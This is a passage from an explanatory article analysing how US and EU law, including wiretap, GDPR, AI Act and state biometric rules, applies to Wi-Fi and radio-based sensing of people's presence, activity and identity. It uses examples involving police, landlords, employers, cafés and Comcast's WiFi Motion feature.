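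These rules govern transmission, so they also do not cover a receiver that only listens, such as a device that analyses a neighbour's Wi-Fi. Nor do they cover microphones and floor sensors, which transmit nothing. The people being sensed have less freedom to respond, because blocking the signals means transmitting. Rodrigues notes that Switzerland classes jamming equipment as war material and forbids private use, and US law also prohibits jammers.

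### Wiretap law

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept the contents of other people's communications with a device. It applies to private individuals as well as police, and victims can sue. If someone recovers a private conversation from the vibrations of an object in the room, the Act should apply as it would to a hidden microphone. But the Act generally does not protect information about a person's presence, breathing or how they walk, because these are not communications. The export rule on interception devices has the same limit.

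BFI reports are a harder case because they are messages. An eavesdropper could argue that the Act permits people to receive communications that are readily accessible to the public, including unencrypted reports. In *Joffe v. Google* (2013), the Ninth Circuit let a lawsuit go ahead over Google's Street View cars, which had collected data from unencrypted home networks. The ruling helps victims of eavesdropping, but the data in that case included emails and passwords, which are more obviously communications than a report on a radio channel. Encrypting the feedback would make the eavesdropper's argument much weaker.

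The Act does little to restrict whoever runs the router. A café that analyses reports sent to its own router is not intercepting them, because it is their recipient.

### European data protection and AI law

The GDPR defines personal data broadly, as any information about an identifiable person, whatever sensor collected it. A log of movement in a one-person flat is therefore personal data, while a headcount that nobody can link to an individual is not. If a company uses the data to infer illness, stricter rules on health data apply. Recognising people by how they walk usually requires their explicit consent, which an employer will find hard to rely on because staff may not feel free to refuse.

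The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so a person who uses motion alerts to watch a partner at home may fall outside the regulation. But in the 2014 *Ryneš* case, the EU's highest court held that the exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. By the same logic, it would not cover a sensor deliberately set up to monitor the flat next door. Criminal laws on stalking may apply inside the home, but they require proof of a pattern of behaviour.

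The EU AI Act gives more protection against identification. Its recitals list gait and heart rate among the features a biometric system can use, so a system doesn't need a camera to come under the Act. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has prohibited police from identifying people remotely in real time in public places, with exceptions such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Each use under an exception needs authorisation from a court or an independent authority. A police force that used café Wi-Fi to recognise protesters as they walked past would normally break this rule. But the prohibition does not cover private homes, and the Act does not apply to systems used only for national security.

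The Act has also prohibited emotion recognition at work and in schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer could not use footstep vibrations to judge whether staff were angry. The prohibition would not cover a system that detected only fatigue, because the recitals treat fatigue as a physical state.

A private café that recognises its customers breaks neither prohibition, but its system would count as high-risk. So would many systems that monitor how employees behave or perform. High-risk systems need human oversight, and employers must tell staff before using one. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, gives 2 December 2027 as the latest date for them to start for systems of this kind. Anyone relying on the later date should check the current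 text in the EU's Official Journal.

### US state biometric laws

Illinois has the best-known American biometric law, partly because victims can sue for at least $1,000. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. It does not list gait, so a company in Illinois could identify people by their walk without the consent it would need to identify them by their face. Texas law covers a similar list.

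Newer laws go further. California's consumer privacy law covers gait and keystroke patterns that contain identifying information. It also covers information that a company could reasonably link to a household, so it can apply to a motion history. But the law applies only to businesses above certain sizes, and individuals can sue mainly over data breaches. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers identifying gait patterns and vital signs and lets consumers sue, but it does not protect people as employees.

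The table shows how far each law covers information sensed without a camera.

| Law | Presence | Activity | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Wiretap Act | No, except perhaps when someone reads it from intercepted messages | Speech, but rarely movement | Only through intercepted communications |
| GDPR | Yes, if the data can be linked to a person | Yes, with stricter rules for health | Yes, with strict rules for biometric data |
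| EU AI Act | Mostly no | Emotion recognition and some monitoring of staff | Yes, including by gait |
| Illinois biometric law | No | No | Voice, but not gait |
| California privacy law | Yes, if a covered business can link it to a person or household | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, including by gait |
| Washington health-data law | Generally no | Vital signs and other health information | Yes, including by gait |

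Rules that don't name a technology can also help. Connecticut requires employers to give written notice before monitoring staff electronically, and its definition of such monitoring includes radio. It also prohibits electronic surveillance in toilets, locker rooms and staff lounges. MIT Technology Review reports that the National Domestic Workers Alliance helped pass laws in several states that forbid anyone to "monitor or record" in bathrooms. The word "monitor" could cover a sensor that takes no pictures.

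A California privacy statute applies an idea close to *Kyllo* to private individuals. It covers anyone who uses a device to capture an image, sound or "other physical impression" of private activity that they could otherwise have obtained only by trespassing. A court could read "other physical impression" to include a radio trace.

### Comcast's WiFi Motion

Comcast's motion feature is an example of how these rules apply to an ordinary product. It is off by default. To turn it on, the account holder accepts the terms in an app and chooses up to three stationary devices, such as a smart plug or a printer.

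According to Comcast's *WiFi Motion FAQs*, customers can see seven days of past events. Each event shows which device sensed the movement, but not exactly where in the home it occurred. A device in the bedroom would still reveal roughly when somebody got up. The FAQs do not commit Comcast to deleting the records after seven days.

The service detects more movement than it sends alerts about. Xfinity says that at the highest sensitivity it may pick up the wave of a hand. Customers can filter out pets under about 40 pounds, but the same setting can miss a small child, and the app still shows the filtered movement live. Comcast recommends a lower sensitivity for homes that share walls with neighbours. That advice is sensible, but it implies that the service can detect people next door, who never see the terms.

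Comcast (2026) said at the August relaunch that the feature does not identify individuals, but if only one person lives in a home, anyone it detects is probably that person.

In Comcast's help pages from before the relaunch, the clause that lets the company disclose motion data to the authorities without further notice begins with "Subject to applicable law". Schneier's quotation omits those words. They mean that any constitutional or statutory requirement for a warrant would still apply, whatever the customer had accepted. But Comcast does not promise in the clause to insist on a warrant where the law is unclear, as it is for motion logs. It could make that promise and publish the number of requests for motion data it receives.

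The terms also limit customers to "lawful, residential purposes". A café or an employer that used the feature to watch people would break its contract. Comcast says it does not monitor the motion data, so it would probably learn of the breach only if somebody complained.

### How a victim would find out

People scanned by police are most likely to learn of it if they are charged with a crime. Denson could challenge the use of radar because the government admitted it. If officers scan a home and take no further action, the occupants may never find out, and US agencies used these radars for more than two years with little public knowledge. Even a defendant who finds out may gain nothing, because the court may admit the evidence if police relied in good faith on a defective warrant. A law could require officers to log every scan and notify the occupants afterwards, with a delay if notice would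 endanger an investigation.

Tenants have less evidence, since the sensing is hard to notice. A tenant might become suspicious if the landlord seemed to know when they were away. Proving the sensing would probably require the landlord's router or app records, which the tenant could demand only after starting a lawsuit. The law in many places would then favor the tenant. In *Hamberger v. Eastman* (1964), New Hampshire's highest court let a couple sue a landlord who had hidden a listening device in their bedroom, without proving that he had listened. A judge could treat a hidden radio sensor the same way.

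Employees may learn about workplace sensing from a legally required notice, a union or a colleague in the IT department. US labour law generally forbids employers to spy on union activity, whatever sensor they use, so workers who find evidence of such spying can file a complaint.

Café customers in the EU can ask what data the café holds about them. But if the café stores gait data without names, it may be unable to tell which records belong to the person asking. The customer might have to walk past the sensor again so the café can find a match. A sign at the door would inform customers better, and a regulator can check for one without waiting for a complaint. New York City already requires cafés and shops that collect customers' biometric identifiers to post a sign, though its law doesn't mention gait.

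Laws on who may use sensing can restrain organisations that keep records, employ people who might report misuse, and have something to lose. They are much less effective against one person with a receiver, so encrypting the feedback matters even where spying is illegal.

| Use | Main US rules | Main EU rules | How the person sensed might find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police outside a home | *Kyllo* points to a warrant. FCC limits cover some radar, and *Chatrie* may protect company records | National police and surveillance law, and human rights law. The AI Act's prohibition covers public places only | Evidence in a prosecution, or a notice if the law requires one |
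| Landlord sensing a tenant | Privacy lawsuits. Wiretap law if the sensor recovers speech | GDPR, and national criminal and tenancy law | The landlord knows too much, or the tenant finds the device |
| Employer sensing staff | Labour law on union activity, and state laws such as Connecticut's and California's | GDPR, the prohibition on emotion recognition, and later the high-risk duties | Written notice, a union, a colleague or a data request |
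| Café recognising customers | State biometric laws that cover gait, and perhaps New York City's rule on signs | GDPR consent rules, and later the high-risk duties | A sign, an inspection or a data request that the café may be unable to answer |
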